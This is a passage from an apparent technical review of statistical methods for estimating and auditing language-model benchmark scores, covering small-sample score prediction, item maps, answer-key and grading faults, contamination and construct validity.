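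### Measuring how similar two models are

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether prediction errors grow as targets become less similar to the panel. Since accurate models agree on most items anyway, they used a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which the two models have the same result, whether right or wrong. The agreement expected by chance, c_exp, depends on their accuracies p₁ and p₂:

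c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means their results are identical. A target's similarity to the panel is its average similarity to all the panel models.

Suppose a target model solves 90 of 100 items and a panel model solves 60. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. If both models solve 58 items and both miss 8, they agree on 66. The similarity is then (0.66 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.19, far lower than the raw agreement of 66%.

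Scores close to 0% or 100% are easier to estimate from any sample, so Zhang and colleagues divided each error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the target's accuracy. They then correlated these adjusted errors with the target's similarity to the panel. For almost every method, errors were larger when the target was less similar. Random sampling doesn't use the panel and, as expected, showed no such pattern. For Random-Sampling-Learn, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The pattern is consistent, but a correlation of −0.2 is weak, so one can't tell from similarity alone how wrong a particular estimate is.

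The measure also depends on how far apart the two models are in overall accuracy. In the example, agreement is highest when the target solves all 60 items that the panel model solves. They then agree on those 60 and on the 10 that both miss, so their similarity is only (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.29. Two models that each solve 90 items can reach 1. A much stronger target will therefore score low even if the same items are hard for both models. A low score could mean that the target has different strengths and weaknesses, or just that it is better at everything.

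The formula is also hard to use in practice because it requires the target's results on the whole benchmark, which a short test is meant to avoid collecting. A tester could estimate the similarity from the coreset, but 50 items would give only a rough figure.

### Correcting predictions with the target's own results

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a statistical technique that Zhang and colleagues adapted to benchmarks. It uses the panel to improve on random sampling without relying on the panel being right. For a benchmark of N items, the method has four steps:

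1. Choose n items at random and run the target model on them.
2. Fit a ridge regression to these n items that predicts the target's result on an item from the panel's response record. Each target gets its own regression.
3. Use the regression to predict the target's result on every item, including the n items it has already attempted.
4. Calculate the estimate:

estimate = tested score + ((N − n) / N) × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on tested items)

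Suppose a target solves 40 of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000, so its tested score is 80%. The predictions average 0.80 on these 50 items and 0.76 on the other 950. According to the regression, the sample was slightly easier than the rest of the benchmark. The estimate is therefore 0.80 + 0.95 × (0.76 − 0.80) = 0.762, or 76.2%.

The correction uses only the difference between the two average predictions. If they had been 0.50 and 0.46, the estimate would still be 76.2%. The estimate therefore doesn't change if the regression's predictions for the target are 30 points too low on every item.

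The method works even when its predictions have nothing to do with the target's abilities. Because the tested items are a random sample, their average prediction differs from that of the untested items only by chance. As the sample grows, this difference shrinks towards zero, and the estimate approaches the average of the target's own results, which itself approaches the true score. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent. Random-Search-Learn isn't consistent for a target outside the panel's range, because it learns from the panel how coreset results relate to full scores, without testing that relationship on the target.

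For model G, the regression has to make the same prediction for q6 and q7, so at least one of the two predictions will be wrong. But a random sample is as likely to include q6 as q7, so this doesn't systematically make the estimate too high or too low.

This argument fails if the items are chosen by clustering instead of at random. It is also a large-sample argument, and 50 items isn't a large sample. AIPW fits the regression to the same items it uses for the correction, so the regression may overfit and leave a small bias.

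Being consistent doesn't make AIPW much better than random sampling. By the formula that Zhang and colleagues cite, it can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most this fraction:

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Here ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual results on individual items. When n is small compared with N, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the variance by up to 49% and the typical error by up to 29%. For a correlation of 0.5, the reductions are up to 25% and 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured similar average error reductions with 50 items: 30% in the random split and 13% for stronger targets. Weak models' results give less information about which items a strong model will solve, so ρ falls and AIPW gets closer to a plain average.

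The gain also shrinks as n/N grows. With 200 items, AIPW reduced the error by only 12% in the random split and 2% for stronger targets. Eleven of the 19 benchmarks have at most 1,000 items, so 200 items is at least a fifth of each.

ImageNet is so large that n/N hardly matters. After the adjustment for accuracy, AIPW with 50 ImageNet images had a lower average error than random sampling with 100. But for the models least similar to the panel, 100 random images gave better estimates. Someone testing an unusual model is therefore better off doubling the random sample, if possible, than using AIPW on the smaller one.

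### Choosing panel models for each target

TailoredBench, a method by Yuan and colleagues, keeps the clustering but bases it on the panel models that behave most like the target. To show why this might help, they used the panel's records to cluster the items of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The mean distance from an item to the centre of its cluster was 10.09 when measured with the panel's records, and 12.48 for the same clusters when measured with the target models' records.

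This 24% increase shows that the clusters fit the targets less well, but it probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups of models. Clusters fit the data they were built from better than they fit new data, even when both come from the same population. Building clusters from half of the panel and testing them on the other half would show how much of the increase is due to this effect.

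TailoredBench has four steps:

1. Cluster the items using the whole panel, and run the target on the ten cluster centres.
2. Find the panel models whose results on these ten items are closest to the target's. Every target on a benchmark gets the same number of models, for example 40 on GSM8K.
3. Cluster the items again using only the selected models' records. Keep the ten items as centres, and add new ones until there are 20 to 40 in total.
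4. Run the target on the new centres, and estimate its result on each remaining item from its result on the centre of that item's cluster.

Step 4 adjusts for differences in difficulty within a cluster. If x is the centre and x′ another item in its cluster, the estimate is

result on x′ = (result on x + 0.5) × (m′ + 0.5) / (m + 0.5) − 0.5

where m and m′ are the selected models' average results on x and x′. Suppose these models average 0.8 on the centre and 0.6 on the other item. If the target solves the centre, its estimated result on the other item is 1.5 × 1.1 / 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.77. If it misses the centre, the estimate is −0.08, which is impossible as a chance of success. Such values can still contribute to a reasonable average, but they are poor predictions for single items.

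Yuan and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks with more than 300 models in total. With 20 to 40 items, its mean absolute error was on average 31.4% lower than the best competing method's. With 30 items, the error fell from 4.3 to 1.8 points on HellaSwag and from 4.1 to 3.3 on GSM8K. It fell little or not at all on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image.

The comparison covered random sampling, Anchor Points and gp-IRT. It left out AIPW, and also regression on random items, which beat all three in Zhang and colleagues' random split. It is therefore unclear how much of its improvement TailoredBench would keep against stronger methods.

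The main experiments also don't show how well the method would work on stronger models. Yuan and colleagues divided the models into panel and targets at random, so most targets were similar in strength to some panel models, and the 31.4% figure measures interpolation.

They came closer to extrapolation in a smaller experiment on GSM8K, where all the targets were Llama models. They compared two panels of equal size, one with Llama models and one without. Leaving out the Llama models raised TailoredBench's error from 2.2 to 3.1 points and gp-IRT's from 3.8 to 6.4. Anchor Points had almost the same error with both panels, but ranked the targets much less accurately without the Llama models. TailoredBench was the most accurate method with either panel, which is encouraging for targets from an unfamiliar family. But the panel without Llama models may still have contained models as strong as the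 targets.

Only G's own results can separate q6 from q7, whichever panel models are selected. A tester who expects a strong target can treat the items that no panel model solved as a separate group and test a random sample of them. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items has 300 such items, and the target solves 6 of 15 chosen at random. The best estimate is then that it would solve about 120 of the 300, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points for the group, or 4 points on the total score. A coreset that used one item to represent all 300 would give an estimate of either 0 or 300.

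## What nearby items have in common

When two items lie close together, mostly the same models solve them. The items may cover the same subject, require the same skill or be equally hard, but they may also just have the same correct answer or the same kind of mistake in the answer key. We can't tell from the distance which of these is the cause.

Items q4 and q5 in the toy table test the same skill but lie as far apart as possible, because their correct answers differ and each of the six models gives the same answer to both. Suppose the test had another yes-or-no question, on an unrelated subject, with the correct answer "Yes". If each model gave its habitual answer, the question's record would be 101010, the same as q4's. The map would then group items by their correct answers and separate items that test the same skill.

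### Subject and skill

*JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) compared such groups with the 57 subjects of MMLU. It calculated each question's position from its wording, using a method trained to make the positions predict which of 112 models answered correctly. It then sorted the questions into 57 clusters. The clusters and the subjects agreed at 0.38 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. Only 35% to 37% of the questions belonged to the most common subject in their cluster. The match might be even weaker for positions based on raw response records, since using the wording tends to keep questions on the same subject together.

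Some of the mismatches make sense. Yao and colleagues looked for questions outside mathematics that lay in the same direction as the mathematics questions. One, from virology, gives the size of a city and its number of cases of a disease and asks for the prevalence, which takes division more than knowledge of virology. Another asks how much Japan's GDP per person grew between 1950 and 2016. Yao and colleagues consider this mainly arithmetic too, but a model can't calculate the answer without knowing the figures, so "arithmetic" may be the wrong name for what these questions share.

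Questions on the same subject can also depend mainly on different factors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives two psychology items from MMLU-Pro as an example. One asks for the main types of conduct disorder, and the other is about a therapist who receives a letter from an ethics committee. In *Learning More from Less*, the item embeddings varied most with difficulty, but among items of similar difficulty, those from the same subtask still grouped together.

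### A map that allows for ability and difficulty

Luo and colleagues mapped the items of BIG-Bench Hard with a method that accounts for overall ability and difficulty separately. This method, the latent space item response model (LSIRM), comes from Jeon, Jin and colleagues' *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (2020). It gives every language model m and every item i a point on the same map, and predicts the chance p of a correct answer by

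ln(p / (1 − p)) = θₘ + βᵢ − ‖zₘ − wᵢ‖

Here θₘ is the language model's overall performance and βᵢ is how easy the item is. The last term is the straight-line distance between the language model's point zₘ and the item's point wᵢ. If θₘ + βᵢ = 2, the chance of success is 82% when the points are 0.5 apart and 38% when they are 2.5 apart. Two language models with equal overall performance can therefore have very different chances of answering the same item correctly.

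A simulation by Jeon and colleagues shows that the distances reflect dependence among answers beyond what ability and difficulty explain. They simulated the answers of 200 test takers to 14 items. When only ability and difficulty determined the answers, all the points ended up near the centre of the map. They then made the first 100 test takers' answers to the first seven items depend on one another, and likewise the other 100 test takers' answers to the other seven. The items formed two separate groups, each close to the test takers whose answers to those items were dependent.

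On a map of the toy table, q4 would lie near A, C and E, and q5 near B, D and F. Luo and colleagues' two-dimensional map shows 1,348 language models and 5,761 items, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The items of the Navigation task form two clumps on this map, one for each correct answer, as the first section described.

### Neighbours with the same correct answer

To check whether other tasks have the same pattern, Luo and colleagues found each item's ten nearest neighbours within its own task and counted how many had the same correct answer. They summarised the result as

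A = (O − N) / (1 − N)

O is the average share of an item's neighbours that have the same correct answer as the item. N is the average of that share over 200 random shuffles of the correct answers among the task's items. An alignment A of 0 means that neighbours share an answer no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always do. Navigation has 145 "No" items and 105 "Yes" items, so N is about 0.51. If 98% of neighbours had the same answer, A would be (0.98 − 0.51) / 0.49 = 0.96.

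| Correct answers | Items | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | 937 | 0.963 |
| True / False | 250 | 0.894 |
| Valid / Invalid | 250 | 0.701 |
| Letters, such as A or B | 4,074 | 0.365 |
| Numbers | 250 | 0.137 |

The pattern is almost perfect for yes-or-no items but much weaker for letter items, which make up 71% of the benchmark. The three types with only two possible answers together make up a quarter.

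Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, has one of the clearest splits. Three models had these results:

| Model | "Yes" items solved, of 122 | "No" items solved, of 128 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 | 122 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| calme | 111 | 118 | 229 |

The data show only whether each answer was correct, but a model that always answered "Yes" would have exactly BgGPT's results. BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma answered similar numbers of puzzles correctly, but none of the same ones. Only calme's results suggest that it can solve the puzzles.

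Letter answers can produce a milder version of this. In the Ruin Names task, where a model chooses the humorous edit of a name, two variants of Mistral 7B solved 109 and 113 of the 250 items. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

### Scoring the letter or the text

The grouping could come from the questions, from the models' habits or from the scoring procedure. To test the effect of scoring, Luo and colleagues ran 18 models on 2,399 items from BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. They used three procedures:

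- **Text without letters.** The prompt lists the options without letters, and the option whose full text has the highest probability counts as the answer.
- **Text with letters.** The prompt shows a letter before each option, but the scoring still compares the full texts.
- **Letters.** The prompt is the same as in the previous procedure, but the scoring compares the probabilities of the letters.

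With the same prompt, scoring the letters instead of the text raised the alignment by 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.13). Without the weakest model, the increase was 0.06. Showing the letters but scoring the text slightly lowered the alignment. Changing only the scoring can therefore move two items closer together or farther apart.

It's less clear that the letters themselves cause the increase. The probability of a text falls with every added word, and Luo and colleagues didn't correct for length, so text scoring, unlike letter scoring, favours short options. The main comparison also leaves out items with fewer than three options, so it can't explain the yes-or-no items, where the grouping was strongest.

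Another test gave the options different letters but kept their wording and order. Models kept the same option in 57% of 43,182 comparisons and the same letter in only 19%, so most choices didn't follow the letter. They could still have followed the position, because a model that always picks the second option would also keep its choice.

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tried to remove such cues. They gave all options the same label, asked models for the whole answer, and matched it to the options by similarity of meaning. This cut the variance in accuracy across different option orders to about a third, with little loss in average accuracy. Records collected this way should depend less on the position of the correct option.

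### A habit can hide a skill

None of the six models in the toy table shows any skill at q4 and q5, but they may still have it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, gave 12 models yes-or-no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer, and all 12 leaned towards "No". To correct for this, they measured the average log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on 100 questions and subtracted them from the log-probabilities on every other question.

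Suppose the averages are −1.5 for "Yes" and −0.5 for "No", and the values on one question are −0.9 for "Yes" and −0.7 for "No". The uncorrected answer is "No". Subtracting the averages gives 0.6 for "Yes" and −0.2 for "No", so the answer becomes "Yes". "No" was more probable on this question, but "Yes" was more probable than it usually is for this model.

On bAbI, a test of reading comprehension, the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions and scored 59%. The correction raised its score to 88%. The model already had most of the skill, but the right-or-wrong records didn't show it, which is another reason to record probabilities where they are available.

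These habits can change with the prompt and dataset, even within one model. Bhatt and Ivanova also applied corrections from one setting in another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Only 10% of transfers to a related model succeeded, as did 10% to a different prompt and 22% to a different dataset. An adjustment that assumes each model has a constant preference for "No" is therefore likely to be wrong for many tasks.

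### Taking the answers out of the score

Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's results depend on the correct answer by adding a term to the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θₘ + βᵢ − ‖zₘ − wᵢ‖ + δₘ,꜀

The new term is positive if model m does better than otherwise expected on items with correct answer c, and negative if it does worse. One version has a single effect for each of 41 correct answers across the whole benchmark. The other has a separate effect for each of 123 combinations of task and answer. The alignment of the yes-or-no items fell from 0.963 to 0.368 in the 41-answer version and to 0.108 in the task-specific version.

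They then ranked the models with and without their average answer effect. A variant of Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 items and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. In the 41-answer version, the average effect was +0.84 for the Phi model and −1.30 for the DeepSeek model. Removing it moved the Phi model from rank 396 to 814 and the DeepSeek model from 344 to 97. The median change among all 1,348 models was 61 places.

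These movements depend heavily on a convention. Adding 1 to a model's overall performance and subtracting 1 from all of its answer effects changes no prediction, so the data can't determine how to divide the score between them. Luo and colleagues require each model's effects to average zero over the 41 answers, with every answer counted equally. But 17 of those answers are numbers from one counting task with only 250 items, so the adjusted score gives this task far more weight than its 4% share of the benchmark. The DeepSeek model solved 61% of the task and the Phi model 39%.

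If the effects had to average zero over the items instead, every model's average answer effect would be zero, and removing it would change no ranks. The rank changes also depend on the version used. In the task-specific version, the Phi model ended up at rank 615 and the DeepSeek model at 229, and the median change was only 22 places.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether this kind of adjustment makes letter scoring agree better with text scoring, and found that it reduced the agreement. With all 18 models, the ranking from letter scoring had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from text scoring without letters, but only 0.90 after they removed the estimated letter effects. Text scoring has its own biases and isn't the true ranking, but this result gives no reason to treat the adjusted ranks as a better measure of ability.

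The map contains information beyond the correct answers, at least for the models and items tested. For 100 of the models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the results and predicted them from the rest, with and without the map distances. Both sets of predictions included answer effects for each task. The distances improved the predictions in all ten repetitions, but the gain was small. The typical probability given to the actual result rose from 70% to 72%.

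A more direct test of whether the answer causes a clump is to reword some "Yes" questions so that the correct answer becomes "No". If their records then match those of the other "No" questions, the clumps are due to the answers rather than the skills the questions require.

### Wrong keys and faulty grading

Nearby items can also share a fault. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of bad item: the answer key is wrong, the grading is faulty, the question is ambiguous, or the item tests something other than what it was meant to test.

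A wrong key on a two-option item turns every 1 in the item's record into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. Suppose q3 has two options and the key lists the wrong one. The record for q3 changes from 001110 to 110001, and its correlation with q2 from 0.71 to −0.71. Its nearest neighbour is now q5 instead of q2. Someone reading the map might look for a skill that q3 and q5 share, although only the key has changed.

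If there are more options, models that choose the right answer get a 0, and only those that choose the wrong option listed in the key get a 1. When most of the panel answers correctly, the record is nearly all zeros, and the item is placed among the hardest questions even if it is easy.

Faulty grading can group items by answer format. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream. The grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote out the cents were marked wrong. Other questions about money could have similar records for the same reason. The paper reports faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 93% of the faults were in the grading.

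To find such items, Truong and colleagues calculated each item's average tetrachoric correlation with all the others. If a test measures one ability, these correlations shouldn't be negative. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 had real faults. Precision improved with more models and more developers, and the team recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

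### An audit of seven benchmarks

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a panel of 114 models to search 20,986 items for wrong answer keys. In four of their seven benchmarks, the task is to pick the best of several responses to a request. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, another set of mathematics problems. To keep near-copies of models out of the panel, they chose models so that no two had results with a correlation of 0.8 or more.

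Their method uses a version of the IRT formula with a floor and a ceiling:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong one does. The audit had four steps:

1. Remove the items on which the most common answer was invalid or tied, and those on which every model that writes text gave the same answer. This left 19,164 items.
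2. Estimate the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better.
3. Keep these abilities fixed and fit the formula to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 1, the chance of matching the key rises with ability. With d = 0, it falls towards zero.
4. Flag the item if the version with d = 0 makes the observed results more probable. The bigger the difference, the more suspicious the item.

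This flagged 874 items. Land and Bikel then showed GPT-5.4 strong models' arguments for the key and for the main alternative, and had it judge the keys. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% were mislabelled.

A much simpler method did almost as well. Ranking the items by how many of the ten strongest models answered differently from the key gave 79% for the top 874 items and 91.5% for the top 200. Most of the useful signal therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the key. A smaller panel may also be enough. Of the 100 most suspicious items, 98% were mislabelled when all 114 models were used, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

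The hit rates may be somewhat too high because the judge, itself a strong model, probably shares some mistakes with the models whose disagreement raised the suspicion. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the order of the items, but that doesn't rule out mistakes common to many strong models. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves, except those from GPQA. They found that the judge detected many faults but sometimes accepted a key when neither answer was clearly better.

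Some faults are obvious. One item asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key gives 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. Another item asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The original answer was 209.1 metres, but someone introduced a wrong key when turning the problem into a ten-option question for MMLU-Pro, and the mistake carried over into a later benchmark, JudgeBench.

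Other faults come from the way a benchmark was built, so they can affect many items at once. In one part of RM-Bench, the method flagged 32% of the items. RM-Bench pairs a short response, which the answer key marks as better, with a longer one that contains a planted error. But some of the short responses don't do the task, such as one that only restates a request for a program in a sentence. Such items could form a tight group on a map even if their requests had nothing else in common.

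### When every model is wrong

The first step of the audit removed 27 items that every text-generating model had answered differently from the key. Land and Bikel read these separately. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and found no single best answer for the other five, so none of the 27 was just too hard.

Items that are too hard for every model also produce a record of zeros, and the later levels of ARC-AGI-3 were probably too hard for models from March 2026. Faults are a more likely explanation when the panel is strong and the benchmark is old. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources. They traced 148 to errors in the benchmark or its grader and four to the models.

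### Leaked items

An item leaks when it ends up in a model's training data. The model may then give the right answer from memory, which adds a 1 to the record without showing any skill. Items q3 and q5 in the toy table differ for models B, C, E and F. If both items had leaked to C and E, and those models had memorised the answers, the distance between the items would fall from 4 to 2.

In psychometric terms, a leaked item shows differential item functioning, because it is easier for the exposed models than for equally able models that never saw it. Comparing older and newer models can confuse leakage with ability, because newer models are usually also stronger. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) instead compares how well each model does on a question and on a paraphrase of it. A model should do about equally well on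 both if it knows the subject, but better on the original wording if it memorised the question.

They first tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models did about 19 percentage points better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap for an untrained version. For models trained only on legitimate practice questions, the difference was −1 point, but there were only two such models.

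The subtraction is necessary because a paraphrase can be harder than the original. On HellaSwag, even models with no known exposure did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases. Without the subtraction, almost every model would have appeared to memorise the test.

Xiao and Cheng then tested 47 public models on four benchmarks. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed a clear advantage over the other models from the original wording, when compared with both paraphrases and newly written questions. The largest advantage was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Ranking the models by the paraphrases gave almost the same order as the original questions, with a correlation of 0.997.

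This is more reassuring about rankings than about maps. The method detects only differences between models, so it would miss an item that all of them had memorised. Such an item would look easy and hardly separate the models. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, found this pattern in leaked items, which had lower IRT difficulty and discrimination. On a map, such items would lie near items that really are easy.

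Wrong answer keys offer another way to look for leaks, because a model that has learned a key may repeat its mistakes. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. They caution that the results can't show whether the benchmarks leaked or the developers tuned the model too closely to them.

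### Sound items with unusual records

Truong and colleagues show mathematically that two sound items can have a negative correlation if the test measures more than one thing and a second trait helps on one item but hurts on the other. A preference for answering "Yes" is such a trait, since it helps on q4 and hurts on q5.

A hard question with a tempting wrong answer can also look mislabelled. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger models know enough to fall for the wrong answer. Land and Bikel suspect this is why their method flagged six of 165 GPQA items. They counted these as false alarms because experts had written and checked the questions. But they didn't examine the six answer keys as they did the others, so some may be wrong.

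In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models flagged 363 items in a test of word meanings, and human reviewers decided which labels to change. They corrected 211, or 58%, and left the other 152 unchanged. Changing every flagged label automatically would have introduced up to 152 new errors.

A normal record doesn't prove that an item is sound, either. *BenchMarker* found that items with writing errors, or with shortcuts that let a model find the answer without the intended skill, had higher discrimination than other items. If stronger models are better at spotting a shortcut, the item separates strong models from weak ones well, and a method that looks for low or negative correlations will miss it. Finding such a fault requires reading the question. So does deciding whether to delete a flagged item, because a sound question that most strong models miss may be the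 only one in the benchmark that reveals a mistake they share.

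## From patterns among models to claims about abilities

Items that the same models tend to solve may not all measure one ability. In psychometrics, a test's construct is the ability or trait its designers want to measure, and the test has construct validity if its scores reflect that construct. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that under the professional standards for educational testing, developers should show that the items reflect the intended construct, and not several unrelated ones, before anyone interprets a total score as a meaningful summary.

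That evidence usually comes from correlations between items. But a correlation depends on the test takers as well as on the items.

### The same items, two panels

Suppose a test has ten chemistry items and ten law items. Each item has a loading of 0.7 on its own skill and 0 on the other. A loading is the correlation between the skill and the item's hidden score, the continuous quantity that tetrachoric correlations also assume. In a factor model, such as those that Hardy and colleagues fitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation between two of these items is

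loading of item 1 × correlation between the skills × loading of item 2

For two items on the same skill, this is 0.7 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.49. For a chemistry item and a law item, the value depends on which models are in the panel. In a panel of general models of different sizes, the larger models might know more about both subjects, while in a panel of specialists, a model's knowledge of one subject might not predict its knowledge of the other.

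| | General models | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two skills | 0.95 | 0 |
| Correlation between items on the same skill | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Correlation between items on different skills | 0.47 | 0 |
| Variation in the first principal component | 50% | 27% |
| Variation in the second principal component | 4% | 27% |

The items are the same in both cases, but a researcher would probably report that the test measures one ability if they used the first panel and two if they used the second.

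A large enough panel of general models could reveal the difference between 0.49 and 0.47. But with 100 models, a single correlation of this size has a typical sampling error of about 0.08, which is three times the difference. Averaging over many pairs of items removes only some of this error, because the same 100 models supply all the correlations.

Finding that the chemistry and law items separate into two groups also proves more than finding that they don't. If they separate in some panel, and neither the scoring nor faulty items can explain it, then a single ability doesn't account for that panel's results. If they don't separate, the two skills may be the same, or they may just have developed together in these particular models. Finding out would require trying to change one skill without the other, for example by training a model further on chemistry and checking whether it also gets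 better at law.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of validity that requires the construct to exist and differences in it to cause the differences in test results. Correlations across a panel of models can be evidence that the construct doesn't exist, but they can't establish that differences in it cause the differences in results.

### When one number is nearly enough

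Paquin and Jain's study of MMLU is a real example similar to the first panel. They grouped the items as the benchmark's designers did, with 3,153 items from 19 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 items from the other 38 subjects. They fitted an IRT model with a separate ability for each group. Across 1,000 leaderboard models, many of them related, the two abilities correlated at 0.965.

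Paquin and Jain conclude that the two groups of subjects don't measure a single interchangeable ability. To check this, they hid 5% of the results and predicted them from the rest. Predictions that assumed two abilities were better than those that assumed one, by 243.6 units of log-probability, about eight times the standard error.

This improvement is real, but it is spread over 703,696 hidden results, so it is tiny for each one. If the version with one ability typically gave the actual result a probability of 70%, the version with two would give it 70.02%. For most of these models, one number describes performance almost as well as two. About 84% of them had STEM and non-STEM abilities within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. But Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM, and a panel with more models like it would have had a lower correlation between the two abilities.

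Paquin and Jain also interpret the division as factual recall versus multi-step reasoning, and argue that MMLU's total favours recall. The correlation of 0.965 doesn't support this by itself. As they acknowledge, college biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, and formal logic counts as non-STEM but requires reasoning. It would be useful to divide the subjects arbitrarily into groups of 19 and 38 and fit two abilities again. If the predictions improved just as much, the STEM boundary would have no special importance.

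They made a similar check on rankings. Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 22% were not among the 50 best at STEM. Ranking the models by arbitrary blocks of 19 subjects also displaced about 22% of the top 50, so the STEM figure is not by itself evidence for a separate ability.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas. They analysed 29 models' answers to 428 of its multiple-choice items and found that a single general reasoning factor dominates.

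Simulations tested what the methods could detect with only 29 models. One method measured how much of the main variation between items the subject labels explained. In simulated panels with a single ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance, and a value had to exceed 4.2% to count as evidence of separate abilities. The real value was 3.5%, so it did not provide that evidence.

In other simulations, the panel had two or three abilities, one for each group of subjects. The method detected these in 79% of cases when their correlation was 0.8, but in only about 35% when it was 0.9. It would therefore usually have missed abilities as closely related as those in MMLU, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

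One of the HLE results does count against a single ability. Sharma and colleagues ranked the models separately in each subject and compared the rankings. The median correlation between subjects was 0.43. In simulations with a single ability, it averaged 0.68 and was as low as 0.43 in only 0.6% of runs. Separate subject abilities with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 could explain the 0.43, but the first method would almost certainly have detected abilities that distinct. Neither a single ability nor separate subject abilities fit both results well. A skill that some items in several subjects require might explain part of the discrepancy, and Sharma and colleagues note that their tests would miss such a skill. Settling the question would require a larger panel.

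### General ability or model size

Large models tend to do better than small ones on almost everything, so a panel that includes both will produce a strong general factor even if the items require different skills. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this effect of size explains much of what other researchers have called general ability.

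Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 leaderboard models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and a model's number of parameters explained 47% of the differences in that factor. Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor in leaderboard results in 2024 and named it "artificial general ability", but Kearns considers it a proxy for model size.

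To test this, Kearns added model size to the analysis and transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and score. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the transformation alone gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor can't have disappeared because size was added.

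Another of Kearns's results weakens the argument. After Kearns subtracted the part of each task's scores that model size predicts, the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48. If size alone explained the general pattern, the correlation should have fallen much closer to zero. Kearns could reply that the number of parameters is a crude measure, since two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text. A fairer test would repeat the analysis using the computing power spent on training instead of the number of parameters.

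Kearns's method also predicted the strongest models' scores on a left-out task. On 12 of the 19 tasks, its error was lower than that of a method based on principal components, but the average difference was not statistically significant.

Hardy and colleagues studied all six benchmarks on the same leaderboard and treat the general factor as real. They found that it rises reliably with model size, so the disagreement is largely about what to call the factor. A single ability that grows with size can produce the same correlations as several separate skills that all grow with size, and analyzing those correlations alone cannot distinguish the two.

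Differences in training are more informative. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, models trained to follow instructions did better than their general ability predicted on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and worse than predicted on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. This is some evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things, although the models also differed in other ways.

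A good fit doesn't prove that a benchmark's name describes an ability. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to the six benchmarks at random and refitted their factor models, the more flexible models still fitted well. Anyone who reports a separate factor for each benchmark should therefore check that the real grouping fits better than random ones.

### Safety scores that partly measure something else

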